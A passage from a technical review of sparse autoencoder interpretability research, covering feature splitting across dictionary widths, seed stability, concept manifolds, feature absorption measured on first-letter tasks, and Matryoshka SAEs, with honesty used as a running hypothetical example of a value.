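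The last step swaps latents because adding them would count the same thing twice. If the narrow dictionary already supplies an honesty direction h in full, adding a second latent that supplies h makes the total 2h and raises the squared error from 0 to 1.

An earlier post by Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, gives the counts for the smallest pair of dictionaries. They added each of the 1,536 latents of the wider one, by itself, to the dictionary of 768:

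| Latents from the wider dictionary | Lowered the error | Raised the error |
|---|---|---|
| Novel (cosine at most 0.7) | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction (cosine above 0.7) | 281 | 598 |

Adding all 657 novel latents lowered the error by almost 10%. This figure is hard to interpret because the stitched dictionary has an L0 of 53, compared with 39.5 for the ordinary dictionary of 1,536 latents. Bussmann and Leask acknowledge that training with a weaker sparsity penalty would also raise L0 and lower the error.

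One of the novel latents, which is active on the phrase "make sure", gives better evidence of a gap in the narrow dictionary. The closest latent there is active on words like "suggest" and "note", and the two have a cosine similarity of only 0.35. On inputs where the "make sure" latent is active, the narrow dictionary's error is 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the wide dictionary's is 0.29 higher. The same pattern holds on average across the 657 novel latents. The narrow dictionary therefore does worse on inputs for which it has no latent. If the wide dictionary only described the same things more finely, that would not explain the difference.

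The division into two kinds of latent is much less clear. In the table, 310 of the 1,536 latents (one in five) are on the wrong side of the threshold. Some of the 281 reconstruction latents that lowered the error may have done so only by correcting a known flaw of this type of SAE, whose penalty makes all strengths too low. If the narrow dictionary supplies only 0.8h, a latent that adds another 0.3h lowers the error without carrying any new information. Bussmann and Leask call their choice of 0.7 "somewhat arbitrary", and Shi and colleagues stress that the threshold cuts a continuous range of similarities. When Leask and colleagues repeated the procedure on two public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, they used a threshold of 0.4 because latents below that tended to lower the error.

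The threshold would matter a lot for values. In the earlier example of three values in three contexts, the wide dictionary's latent for "honest about medicine" has a cosine of 0.71 with both honesty and medicine, so it only just counts as related to each at a threshold of 0.7. If contexts are twice as strong as values, the cosines become 0.45 with honesty and 0.89 with medicine. At the same threshold, the medicine latent would then seem to split into three, and the honesty latent would seem unrelated to any latent in the wide dictionary. At a threshold of 0.4, the "honest about medicine" latent would still count as related to both.

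Swapping groups of reconstruction latents almost always lowered L0, but the effect on the error is less clear. Leask and colleagues state that swaps lowered the error on average as they moved step by step from 768 to 12,288 latents, yet their results for separate swaps show that most raised it. Both can be true if a few swaps lowered the error a lot. The main benefit of these latents seems to be that fewer need to be active. Some of them also had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with several latents in the smaller dictionary, which would be odd if each were a finer piece of a single broader latent. Leask and colleagues suspected that these were combinations, such as a latent for "blue square" in the larger dictionary when the smaller one had separate latents for "blue" and "square".

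### Taking "Einstein" apart

To test whether latents in wide dictionaries are combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second dictionary on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary instead of on activations. This meta-SAE had 2,304 units, called meta-latents, and rebuilt each decoder direction from about four of them.

A latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. A latent for rugby decomposed into meta-latents for sports, sports leagues, Ireland and words that start with R. A latent for the Android operating system decomposed into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

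These decompositions explained 55.47% of the variance of the decoder directions. If both the decoder directions and the meta-latents were random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the best four of 2,304 meta-latents would explain only about 5%. Leask and colleagues also gave a language model descriptions of the meta-latents active on a given latent and asked it to pick that latent out of five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the four wrong options were random latents, so recognising the general topic would often have been enough.

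The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of about the same width. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest direction from such a dictionary and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE became only slightly worse. Directions that a narrow dictionary learns from activations seem to remain in a wide one as common parts of many latents, even when no single latent represents one of them by itself. A general value may therefore still be found in a wide dictionary.

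This does not show that the wide latents are combinations in the model. In the earlier example, the latents for honesty in medicine, law and code have pairwise cosines of 0.5 because they share one honesty direction. A meta-latent along their average would account for two thirds of the squared length of each. But three separate features that happen to point in similar directions could produce the same decoder directions. Almost half of the variance also remains unexplained, so Einstein may well have his own direction in addition to those for science, fame and Germany.

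The meta-SAE is also a sparse dictionary with a chosen width, so its meta-latents are no more certain to be atomic than the latents they came from. Shi and colleagues point out that the meta-SAE rebuilds decoder weights without testing activations or interventions. A more direct test would add the Einstein direction to GPT-2's activations, separately add the sum of its supposed parts, and compare the effects on the model's output.

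### Training the same dictionary twice

Retraining a canonical dictionary should also produce the same decoder directions. An SAE starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. As a control, Leask and colleagues trained two dictionaries of 3,072 latents that differed only in their seeds. For 94% of the latents in the first, the second had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Randomness in training therefore explains little of the difference they saw between widths.

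Other researchers have found much less agreement. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) cites work by Paulo and Belrose in which dictionaries from different seeds shared only part of their latents. The type of SAE seems to affect agreement more than the matching rule does. Paulo and Belrose used one-to-one matching, whereas Leask and colleagues let several latents match the same partner. That difference probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues tried both rules in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) and got nearly identical sets of matches.

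For their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK dictionaries with 16,384 latents each, apparently at the same point in GPT-2 that Leask and colleagues used. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other runs. They call a latent stable if it has a match in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it has one in at most 5%. The table compares three types of SAE at similar L0. JumpReLU SAEs have a separate learned activation threshold for each latent.

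| Type of SAE | L0 | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries used ReLU, so their 94% is probably close to a best case. Longer training does not fix the problem, since about 8% of TopK latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. Increasing the width from 16,384 to 65,536 latents had inconsistent effects. The unstable share fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M, another small language model.

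Most unstable latents respond to features that no one would mistake for a value, typically words that start with "Tor" or contain "cran". Stable latents more often concern phrases, grammar or groups of related meanings. Unstable latents also matter less to the reconstruction and to the model's next-word predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, because the unstable ones are active less often, and removing the stable ones still had a much larger effect on both.

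Although the unstable latents differ from run to run, they lie in much the same part of the activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues took the main dimensions spanned by the unstable latents in one run and found that these fit the unstable latents of other runs almost as well as those of the original run. They argue that several sets of directions can describe the same subspace, and that each run finds a different one. They tested this on artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. TopK dictionaries recovered the other 80 features in nearly every run. The features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time on average, although the plane itself did reappear.

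In GPT-2, however, the shared region has far more dimensions than a plane. The unstable latents fill about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for the stable ones. Finding two honesty latents from different runs in a region this large would be very weak evidence that they represent the same thing. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that a shared region explains every unstable latent.

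Stability across seeds is still a useful check, because latents can have convincing descriptions even in a model that has learned nothing. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, hardly any latents were stable, but a language model could still write descriptions that predicted when individual latents would be active. A value latent that appears with only one seed is therefore suspect. Stability doesn't prove that a latent matches a feature, though, because absorption lowers the loss for any seed, so repeated training can reproduce the same honesty latent with the same gap for medicine.

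### Many latents along one curve

In the artificial data, the dictionaries could not converge on particular directions within a plane. A language model might also use regions where no direction is special. Weekdays may be an example. Bussmann and Leask found a single weekday latent in their dictionary of 768 latents, and separate latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on in their dictionary of 49,152. A commenter on their post asked whether the day latents are separate alternatives or corners of one continuous region, as red, green and blue are for colour.

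In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied such regions in Llama-3.1-8B. A manifold here is a curved shape with few dimensions. They gave the model sentences such as "They are 30 years old", varied the number, and plotted the activations at layer 19. Ages and temperatures lay along lines that were often curved, days of the week around a circle, and years along a helix.

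They then moved activations along these shapes while the model ran. Moving along the temperature curve smoothly changed the most likely descriptions from words like "cold" to words like "hot". Moving from Wednesday to Thursday on the circle shifted the model's answer about which day it was. So the model's output depends on position along the shape, at least for the five concepts tested (temperature, age, years, colours and days).

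A dictionary could represent such a shape with a few latents that are active everywhere on it and whose directions together span the space it lies in. Bhalla and colleagues call this capture. Alternatively, each latent could cover only a short stretch of the shape, which they call tiling. They trained five types of SAE with 32,768 or 65,536 latents and then rebuilt each shape from only its most useful latents. The reconstruction kept improving long after the number of latents passed the number of dimensions the shape needed, because the dictionaries had spread each shape over many overlapping latents.

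Most latents covered limited ranges. Along the curve for years, some latents were active for a particular decade, and others for years with a particular last digit. A researcher who found only a latent for years ending in 7 would have trouble guessing that it was part of a representation of time.

For colours, days and temperature, Bhalla and colleagues could not tell which latents belonged together from the cosines between their decoder directions. This is a problem for stitching, which finds related latents only by cosine. Statistics on which latents are active together, or exclude each other, worked better. Across different types of SAE, decoder directions agreed only weakly, but the positions that the dictionaries assigned along a given shape agreed well.

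A value might also come in degrees. Suppose a model arranges answers by candour along a half-circle, from an outright lie through evasion at the midpoint to full disclosure, and a dictionary covers it with five evenly spaced latents. Neighbouring decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.71, and those two steps apart have a cosine similarity of 0. The latent for evasion would therefore look unrelated to the latents for lying and for full disclosure. Counting latents would give five values, although they all lie on one half-circle. A wider dictionary could cover the same half-circle with ten latents or fifty, and no count would be correct.

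In this example, a single direction still ranks all the answers correctly, because they fall in the same order along the line from lying to disclosure as they do on the curve. But steering along that line goes through the centre of the circle, where the activation has no component in the plane, and never passes through evasion. A probe could therefore find a single direction for a value even if steering along that direction works badly. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that steering with single latents is often unreliable for this reason.

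It is still unknown whether models represent any value in this way. The closest case in these experiments is political bias, which Bhalla and colleagues list as a one-dimensional continuum. Their method for grouping latents by joint activity recovered it as a coherent group, but they did not include it in the steering tests. Their evidence comes from one layer of one model, mostly on sentences written to vary a single quantity. Shi and colleagues mention a competing explanation for circles, in which a network compresses twelve correlated one-dimensional features into a small space. The circle would then be a by-product of separate features.

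### What a split could mean

Bricken and colleagues regard the finest latents as the closest to the true features, and broader latents as summaries of them. The "make sure" latent fits this view well, as does their own base64 latent for encoded ASCII text. In both cases, widening the dictionary revealed something specific and recognisable that the narrow one had missed or blurred. The main difficulty is that nobody has found the width at which splitting stops. In Dorrell's theory, it continues until each distinct input has its own latent, so the finest latents in a very wide dictionary would reflect the training text as much as the model.

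Leask and colleagues think that many fine latents are compounds of simpler ones, as Wattenberg and Viégas had predicted from the sparsity penalty. Their best evidence is that swapping in latents from the wide dictionary reliably lowered L0 without reliably lowering the error, and that some of these latents were similar to several in the narrow dictionary. But a model may also have a real feature for a combination that is important in its computation. Honesty about medicine could be such a feature if the model had learned to handle medical answers differently. Neither stitching nor the meta-SAE can distinguish a feature like this from a compound that exists only in the dictionary.

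A third possibility is that concepts form a tree, with broad and narrow levels that are equally real. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for such trees within single dictionaries. They used vectors that each represent the whole abstract of a scientific paper, so their results do not directly concern a language model's activations as it generates text. They linked latents that were often active on the same abstracts, kept the strongest links that formed no loops, and pointed each link from the more common latent to the rarer one. This produced families with a broad parent and several narrower children.

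The method removes every loop, so it would find trees in any data. Co-occurrence is a better test, since children in a real tree should appear with their parent much more often than with one another. For astronomy papers, O'Neill and colleagues found that children appeared with their parent 11 times as often as with one another in a dictionary of 3,072 latents, and about 7 times as often in one of 9,216. For computer science papers, the ratio was 2.4 in the smaller dictionary and only 1.2 in the larger one, which is weak evidence for a tree. Only about a quarter to two fifths of all latents belonged to a family with clear descriptions.

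If a model represents a concept as a curve, features cover wider or narrower stretches of it and don't form levels. The steering results of Bhalla and colleagues are the best evidence for this reading, which would also explain why splitting has no obvious end. It suits temperature better than Einstein, and different concepts may well need different readings. Days of the week seem to fit at least two readings, since the model distinguishes seven days and also arranges them in a circle.

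Leask and colleagues also recommend that researchers try several widths and choose the one that suits their task. They tested how well the single best latent in each GPT-2 dictionary could classify text in eight datasets, for example by telling positive product reviews from negative ones. No width was best on all eight. In a separate test on two datasets, they removed up to 50 latents for one concept and checked whether other concepts survived, and wider dictionaries generally did worse. Shi and colleagues review experiments on models that play board games, in which wider dictionaries recovered the state of the board better. A researcher who wants a filter for dishonest answers can follow this advice without deciding which reading is right, but the advice does not help settle the unification claim.

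### Which kinds of unity depend on width

Whether a value is a single latent depends on the dictionary's width, the type of SAE and sometimes the seed. For weekdays, the answer differs between two dictionaries trained on the same GPT-2 model. A claim that a model has a single latent for honesty means little unless it also gives the width, the L0 and the type of SAE.

Whether a value is one direction does not depend on dictionary width, because training another dictionary leaves the model's activations unchanged. But an estimate of that direction from decoder directions can depend heavily on width, and comparing widths is one way to check it. Bussmann and Leask found that their weekday latent pointed close to the average of the day latents. A similar result for honesty in medicine, law and code would not be enough to show a common direction, because a narrow dictionary can learn the sum of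 three unrelated directions, which also points along their average. The cosines among the three wide latents are more informative. They would be near 0 if the directions were unrelated and about 0.5 in the earlier example with a common honesty direction, although similar separate features could also produce 0.5.

Whether a value has one effect is likewise a fact about the model, but the usual experiments intervene on latents, so their results vary with dictionary width. In the same example, steering with the wider dictionary's latent for "honest about medicine" pushes the model towards medicine as strongly as towards honesty. Setting that latent to zero changes only medical answers, even if the model uses the same honesty direction everywhere. A researcher could easily take this as evidence that the model represents honesty about medicine separately. To check, they would have to remove the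 suspected common direction from the activations in medicine, law and code, and see whether honest answers about law and code change as well.

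## Absorption measured in trained models

The proofs and simulations above show that absorption can lower the training loss when one feature implies another. To test whether it happens in a real dictionary, researchers need a property that the model definitely represents and an independent way to tell when a latent should be active. The main measurements use spelling because both are easy to get for it, while they are hard to get for a value such as honesty.

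### First letters

Chanin and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, for the first letter of a word. Each prompt gave a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and stopped just before the answer for a new word. They used single-token words, recorded the activation at each word's token, and kept a fifth of the words for testing.

Anyone can check a word's first letter by looking at it. The word "short" starts with S in every text, so a feature for "short" is a strict child of "starts with S". The task also has a measurable output. When Chanin and colleagues intervened on the model, they compared its score for the correct letter with its average score for the other 25.

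The study tested dictionaries from Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs from Google DeepMind, at widths of about 16,000 and 65,000 and many values of L0. For comparison, it fitted a probe for each letter, then selected the latent whose detector was closest in direction to that probe. Usually one or two latents stood out clearly.

No dictionary did as well as the probes. The measure was F1, which combines two numbers. Precision P is the share of a latent's active tokens that really start with the letter, and recall R is the share of tokens starting with the letter that activate the latent:

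$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Latents in dictionaries with a low L0 were precise but missed many words, while those in dictionaries with a high L0 fired on more of the right words but also on many wrong ones. On average, F1 was best at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best L0 differed between letters, and rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0.

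### The latent that is silent on "short"

One dictionary of 16,000 latents, trained on layer 3 with an L0 of 59, has a latent for "starts with S" with an F1 of 0.81. At that score, it could be missing as many as 32% of the words that start with S. For example, it is inactive on "short", even though the probe classifies the word correctly and the model can spell it. A different latent, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word, is active instead.

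The decoder direction of this "short" latent has a cosine of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the S latent's cosine, but the "short" latent is about five times as strong. A latent's contribution along the probe direction is its strength times this cosine, so the "short" latent supplies about as much of the S direction as the S latent normally does.

Chanin and colleagues then set each latent to zero in turn and measured the change in the letter score. They added back the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so that nothing else would change. Zeroing the "short" latent had an effect of more than 6, while zeroing any other latent had an effect well below 0.5.

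This result alone doesn't prove absorption. The latent might only identify the word, and later layers might then retrieve its spelling. To rule this out, Chanin and colleagues removed the probe direction from the latent's decoder direction and ablated what was left, and the large effect disappeared. The latent's effect on the answer therefore depends on the component along the probe, even though that component makes up only about 1.4% of the decoder direction's squared length (the cosine between the two directions is 0.12).

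The projection test shows that the model uses the S direction on "short" too, so the S latent's exception for that word comes from the dictionary. This holds even if the latent isn't considered to be making a mistake. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats the set of inputs that activate a latent as a concept in its own right, whether or not people have a name for it. By that definition, the latent perfectly represents "starts with S, except for 'short' and some other words". The dictionary in this example still has no single latent for the letter, even though the model has a single direction for it.

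Chanin and colleagues also tried to make the model name a different letter. They set the latent for the correct letter to zero and raised the latent for a randomly chosen letter to its average strength. With the best dictionaries, in layers 7 to 9, these edits often changed the model's answer substantially, but the answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. The edits also worked better with 16,000 latents than with 65,000. Absorption could explain both results, since setting a letter's latent to zero does nothing on a word where that latent is already inactive, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

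### Counting splits and counting absorptions

A letter can also have two latents without any absorption. In a dictionary for layer 0, one latent is active on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L". Chanin and colleagues do not consider this kind of split a major problem, because both latents are easy to find and their labels are accurate.

"A is for Absorption" uses a sparse probe to detect when a letter's feature has split across several latents. A classifier is first fitted on all the latents, with a penalty that favours small weights, and the k latents with the largest weights are kept. An ordinary classifier is then fitted on those k latents alone, for each k from 1 to 15. A letter counts as split if adding one more latent raises F1 by more than 0.03. For L, the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, and each later one by less than 0.01.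 For N, no additional latent raised it by as much as 0.01. Splits were more common in dictionaries with a low L0.

The "short" latent would probably not pass this test, because it covers only a few of the many tokens that start with S. Chanin and colleagues therefore measure absorption separately:

1. Use the sparse probe to find the main latent for the letter, or the main latents if the letter is split.
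2. Collect the words that the full probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are inactive. If there are more than 200, take a random sample of 200.
3. For each of these words, estimate how much ablating each latent would lower the letter score.
4. Count an absorption if the latent with the largest effect leads the next one by at least 1.0 and its cosine with the probe is above 0.025.

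The absorption rate for a letter is the number of absorptions divided by the number of words starting with that letter that the full probe classifies correctly. For example, suppose the probe correctly classifies 1,000 words starting with S, and the S latent is inactive on 150 of them. If 60 of those 150 pass the last step, the rate is 60 of 1,000, or 6%. The method doesn't identify why the latent misses the other 90.

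Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested. Rates were higher in wider dictionaries and in those with a lower L0. The effect of L0 fits the earlier proof, and wider dictionaries have more latents for individual words that can absorb the letter. Rates varied widely between letters but showed no obvious pattern across layers. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in dictionaries they trained on the early layers of two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, including TopK dictionaries. Raising the L0 reduces absorption but makes the latents less precise, so changing it does not solve the problem.

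### Why the rate is probably too low

Chanin and colleagues set the thresholds by hand after inspecting examples. This is probably not a serious weakness, because they report that a required lead anywhere between 0.5 and 3.0 would work equally well. Most absorbing latents also have a cosine of 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe, well above the cutoff.

The method is more likely to miss cases of absorption than to report false ones. It does not count words where several latents share the absorbed direction, or words where the main latent is weakly active instead of inactive. In a simulation where the strength of the parent feature varied a little between inputs, the parent latent often stayed active alongside the child latent, at about a fifth of its normal strength.

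The method also stops working after layer 17. Around layer 18, Gemma 2 2B moves the information about the letter from the word to the position where it will write its answer. Ablating latents at the word then has little effect. Chanin and colleagues believe that absorption continues in later layers. They suggest an alternative that measures how much of the activation's component along the probe comes from a single latent:

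$$\frac{f_i\,(d_i \cdot w)}{x \cdot w}$$

Here x is the activation, w is the probe direction, and f_i and d_i are the strength and decoder direction of the latent. This ratio can be computed at any layer, but it does not show that the model uses the direction. The original method needs a prompt that the model answers in a single token, which is possible for a first letter but much harder for honesty.

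### Word families and a second meaning of absorption

Spelling is an unusual concept, so evidence from concepts with more meaning would help. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies families of words such as "fruit", with children like "apple", "banana" and "pear". However, it uses "absorption" in nearly the opposite sense to Chanin and colleagues, for whom a child latent takes over the parent's direction and the parent latent becomes inactive. In *HiPACE*, a single latent for the shared family direction replaces separate latents for the children. This is closer to merging, so more absorption in one sense can mean less in the other.

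*HiPACE* gives a formula for when one family latent gives a lower loss than separate child latents. Let the parent have direction v and each child have direction v + αr, where v and r are unit vectors and r is specific to that child. The r vectors are perpendicular to v and to one another, and α sets how different the children are. If k children are present at once, the activation is kv plus α times the sum of their r vectors.

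The cost is the squared reconstruction error plus λ for each active latent. A dictionary with one latent per child makes no error and has k active latents, so its cost is λk. A dictionary with a single latent along v has one active latent but loses everything specific to the children, so its cost is λ + α²k. The family latent is at least as cheap when

$$\lambda \ge \lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

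With α = 0.5, this boundary is 0.5 for two children and about 0.31 for five, so a family latent becomes more worthwhile as more children appear together. If only one child is present at a time, the family latent never has the lower loss, because its loss is λ + α² and a child latent's is λ. Separate latents also had the lower penalty in the earlier example of honesty in medicine, law and code.

In 30 artificial settings, the predicted boundary was within 6% of the point where the family latent became more efficient on at least half of the inputs with two or more children. But this only compares the efficiency of two given dictionaries, so it mostly checks the algebra. Trained TopK dictionaries, which are a better test, were close to the prediction in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, which all had 16 children per family, the dictionaries kept a parent latent alongside latents for what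 was specific to each child.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues then looked at public TopK dictionaries for Pythia-160M. They took their families from WordNet, a database that sorts English words into categories. For each family, they estimated the shared direction and the children's directions from activations, and measured how closely the decoder directions matched each of them. The match for the parent minus the average match for the children should be smaller in families with a higher λ_c. They chose the details of this measure on 50 families, fixed them, and then tested new families. The correlations control for family size:

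| Layer | First 50 families | New families |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.68 | −0.61 (75 families) |
| 11 | −0.93 | −0.91 (41 families) |

A control replaced the children in each family with children from other families. None of the 500 random versions had a correlation as strong as the real families did. The result therefore depends on real categories and not just on family size, although the random families did not match the real ones in word frequency or in how similar the words were.

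The test on new families was especially important because an earlier measure had failed. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues had announced in advance that they would count how often the children in a family shared the same strongest latent. They required a correlation of −0.6 or lower and got +0.41. They traced much of this result to family size and then developed the new measure.

Even the successful result has another possible explanation. For families of the same size, the estimate of λ_c depends only on how different the children are, so the correlation means that decoder directions lie closer to the shared direction in families whose children are more similar. The theory predicts this, but the shape of the activations could also produce it, regardless of the sparsity penalty.

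The steering experiment also failed to distinguish parent directions from child directions. Adding a family's shared direction at layer 6 raised the model's score for the correct category word, relative to other words, by a median of 0.0523. Adding a child's direction raised it by the same amount, and adding a random direction had almost no effect. If steering towards "apple" has the same effect as steering towards "fruit", the experiment cannot show whether the model uses a general representation or several specific ones.

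### Latents that miss texts like their own examples

Unlike letters and word categories, most latents do not come with labels. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) developed a test of recall that needs neither labels nor a written description of the latent. They collect 15 short texts that activate a latent, ask GPT-4.1-mini to write ten more of the same kind, and measure the latent's sensitivity, which is the share of the new texts that also activate it.

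They first applied the test to a Gemma Scope dictionary with about a million latents. Of 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores, 82 (about 6%) responded to half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 responded to a fifth or fewer. Most latents with clear descriptions were therefore reliable.

The generated texts could have been poor imitations, so human judges compared them with the original examples without knowing where each text came from. The judges rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its examples, compared with 83% of real activating texts. So in most failures, the latent did not activate on a text where a person would expect it to.

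Sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew wider. It averaged 0.92 to 0.94 in Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with about a million. At a given width, it was higher in dictionaries with a higher L0. Both trends remained after Tian and colleagues controlled for how often latents are active. They found the decline with width in all seven types of SAE they tested. Consistent with these results, the absorption rate rises with width and falls as L0 increases.

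Low sensitivity can have causes other than absorption, and Tian and colleagues did not check whether another latent carried the missing direction. They also excluded rare latents and those that did not reliably respond to shortened versions of their own examples. These exclusions removed 51% of the latents at the narrower width and 79% at the wider one, so the averages cover only the remaining latents, which are probably simpler. In a separate set of 112 smaller dictionaries, the same kind of exclusion raised average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98. The decline in the Gemma Scope dictionaries still held at every cutoff they tried.

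The test is also better at finding scattered gaps than a gap that covers one context completely, which is a problem for values. GPT-4.1-mini writes the new texts under instructions to avoid any kind of variation that is missing from the examples. If an honesty latent is never active on medical answers, none of its 15 examples will be medical, and the new texts probably won't be either. The latent could then score perfectly on sensitivity while missing the whole field.

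### What a silent honesty latent could mean

These measurements concern spelling, word categories and unlabeled latents, so applying them to values is an inference. If absorption affects values similarly, it could mislead researchers in two opposite directions.

Suppose a model uses one honesty direction everywhere, but a latent for medical advice has absorbed it in medicine. A researcher who saw that the honesty latent did not activate on honest medical answers might conclude that the model represents medical honesty separately. Comparing decoder directions might not reveal the mistake. The "short" latent had a cosine of 0.12 with the S probe, far below the thresholds of 0.4 and 0.7 that Leask and colleagues used to find related latents.

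The absorbing latent also doesn't have to be specific to honesty. In one simulation by Chanin and colleagues, the parent feature was absent in 5% of the child feature's appearances. The child latent still took on part of the parent's direction, and the parent latent fell to about two thirds of its normal strength when both features were present. If nearly all the medical text used to train a dictionary is honest, an ordinary medicine latent might absorb some of the honesty direction in the same way.

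Suppose instead that the model represents honesty only in law and code, and has nothing similar in medicine. A researcher who read only the strongest examples of its honesty latent might assume that the latent also covers medicine, and so mistake a value the model has in only some contexts for a shared one. Those examples are evidence of the latent's precision but not of its recall.

In both cases, the dictionary has a clean honesty latent that does not activate on medical answers, so setting it to zero would leave those answers unchanged. A researcher could tell the cases apart by repeating the test used for "short". They would fit an honesty probe on law and code, check whether it also works on medical answers, and find the latents that matter most for honesty there. If removing the probe direction from those latents eliminates their effect, the model uses the same direction in medicine.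 If the probe does not work on medical answers, the result is less clear, because a probe fitted on two fields may have missed a more general direction.

The closest evidence for a concept related to values comes from Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who tried to detect harmful intent in types of prompts that their training data had not covered. SAEs underperformed on this task. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) connects this result to earlier work in which probes on a few latents did worse than ordinary logistic regression. Absorption could cause such a failure, since a few latents for harmful intent would miss prompts where more specific latents carry the direction. A dictionary that never learned the concept well could also cause it, and a low detection score is not enough to tell which cause is responsible.

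## Dictionaries trained to keep general and specific features together

An ordinary SAE tends to lose its general latents because specific ones can reconstruct the same activations with fewer latents active. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) changed the loss function so that keeping a general latent lowers the loss overall.

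### Nested dictionaries

In a Matryoshka SAE, the order of the latents matters. The experimenter chooses increasing sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < mₙ, the last of which is the full width. The first m₁ latents must rebuild the activation without help from the others, the first m₂ must do the same, and so on. Training minimises the sum of these errors:

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big\lVert x - b_{\text{dec}} - \sum_{j \le m_i} f_j d_j \Big\rVert_2^2$$

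Here f_j is the strength of latent j and d_j is its decoder direction. The full loss also has a small term that revives latents that are never active. For their largest experiments, Bussmann and colleagues controlled sparsity with BatchTopK, which keeps the highest scores across a batch of tokens. This fixes the average number of active latents per token but lets the number vary from token to token. With only one dictionary size, the method reduces to an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary.

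This example uses the earlier model with one honesty direction and three child directions, where every honest answer is about exactly one of medicine, law or code. The three fields are equally common, and each dictionary has four latents and two levels. The first level uses only the first latent, and the second uses all four. The table gives the average squared error on honest answers for three possible dictionaries.

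| First latent | Other latents | Error, first latent alone | Error, all four | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | One for each child | 1.00 | 0 | 2 |
| Honesty in medicine | Honesty in law, honesty in code, one unused | 1.33 | 0 | 1 |
| Honesty plus a third of each child | What remains of each child | 0.67 | 0 | 2 |

The ordinary loss includes only the error with all four latents, which is zero in every row, so the split dictionary has the lowest loss because it has the lowest sparsity penalty. The nested loss adds the error with the first latent alone, which penalizes the split dictionary because its first latent covers only one field in three. Nesting therefore makes splitting less favorable, but the split dictionary still has the lowest loss if the penalty for one more active latent is larger than the error that latent saves, which is 0.67 for the best alternative.

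The best first latent in this example combines honesty with a third of each child. Any narrow dictionary is prone to this hedging, and the first level of a nested dictionary is narrow. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about the general case in *HiPACE*. The average activation contains the children as well as the parent, so showing that the first latent will line up with the parent requires a further assumption.

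In practice, the first level contains thousands of latents, and the extra loss terms protect a general latent only from absorption by latents in later levels. If latents for honesty and medical honesty both end up in the first level, the medical honesty latent can still absorb the honesty latent.

### Less absorption, slightly worse reconstruction

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the design on artificial activations built from a tree of features in 20 dimensions. In an ordinary SAE with as many latents as features, parent latents were inactive whenever one of their child features was present. In the nested SAE, the parent latents stayed active, and the decoder directions closely matched the true feature directions.

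They then looked at a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary dictionary of 300 latents had one latent for female words, such as "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. In a dictionary of 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent was inactive on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 latents had separate latents for Lily and Sue, and also a latent for female names that was active even on names with their own latents.

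The main comparison used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 65,536 latents. The Matryoshka dictionary had five levels, the smallest with 2,048 latents. On the first-letter task at an L0 of 40, its absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary. It needed one latent per letter on average, while the BatchTopK dictionary needed three. It explained 70% of the variance in the activations, slightly less than the BatchTopK dictionary's 72%. When Bussmann and colleagues ran the model on the rebuilt activations, its next-word predictions were about as good with either dictionary at higher values of L0. The Matryoshka dictionary took about 50% longer to train.

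They also trained meta-SAEs, the second-level dictionaries of Leask and colleagues, on the decoder directions of both BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. In the largest dictionaries, the meta-latents explained 55% of the variance of the BatchTopK directions and 42% of the variance of the Matryoshka directions. This difference would be expected if narrow latents in Matryoshka SAEs no longer each contain a copy of their parent's direction.

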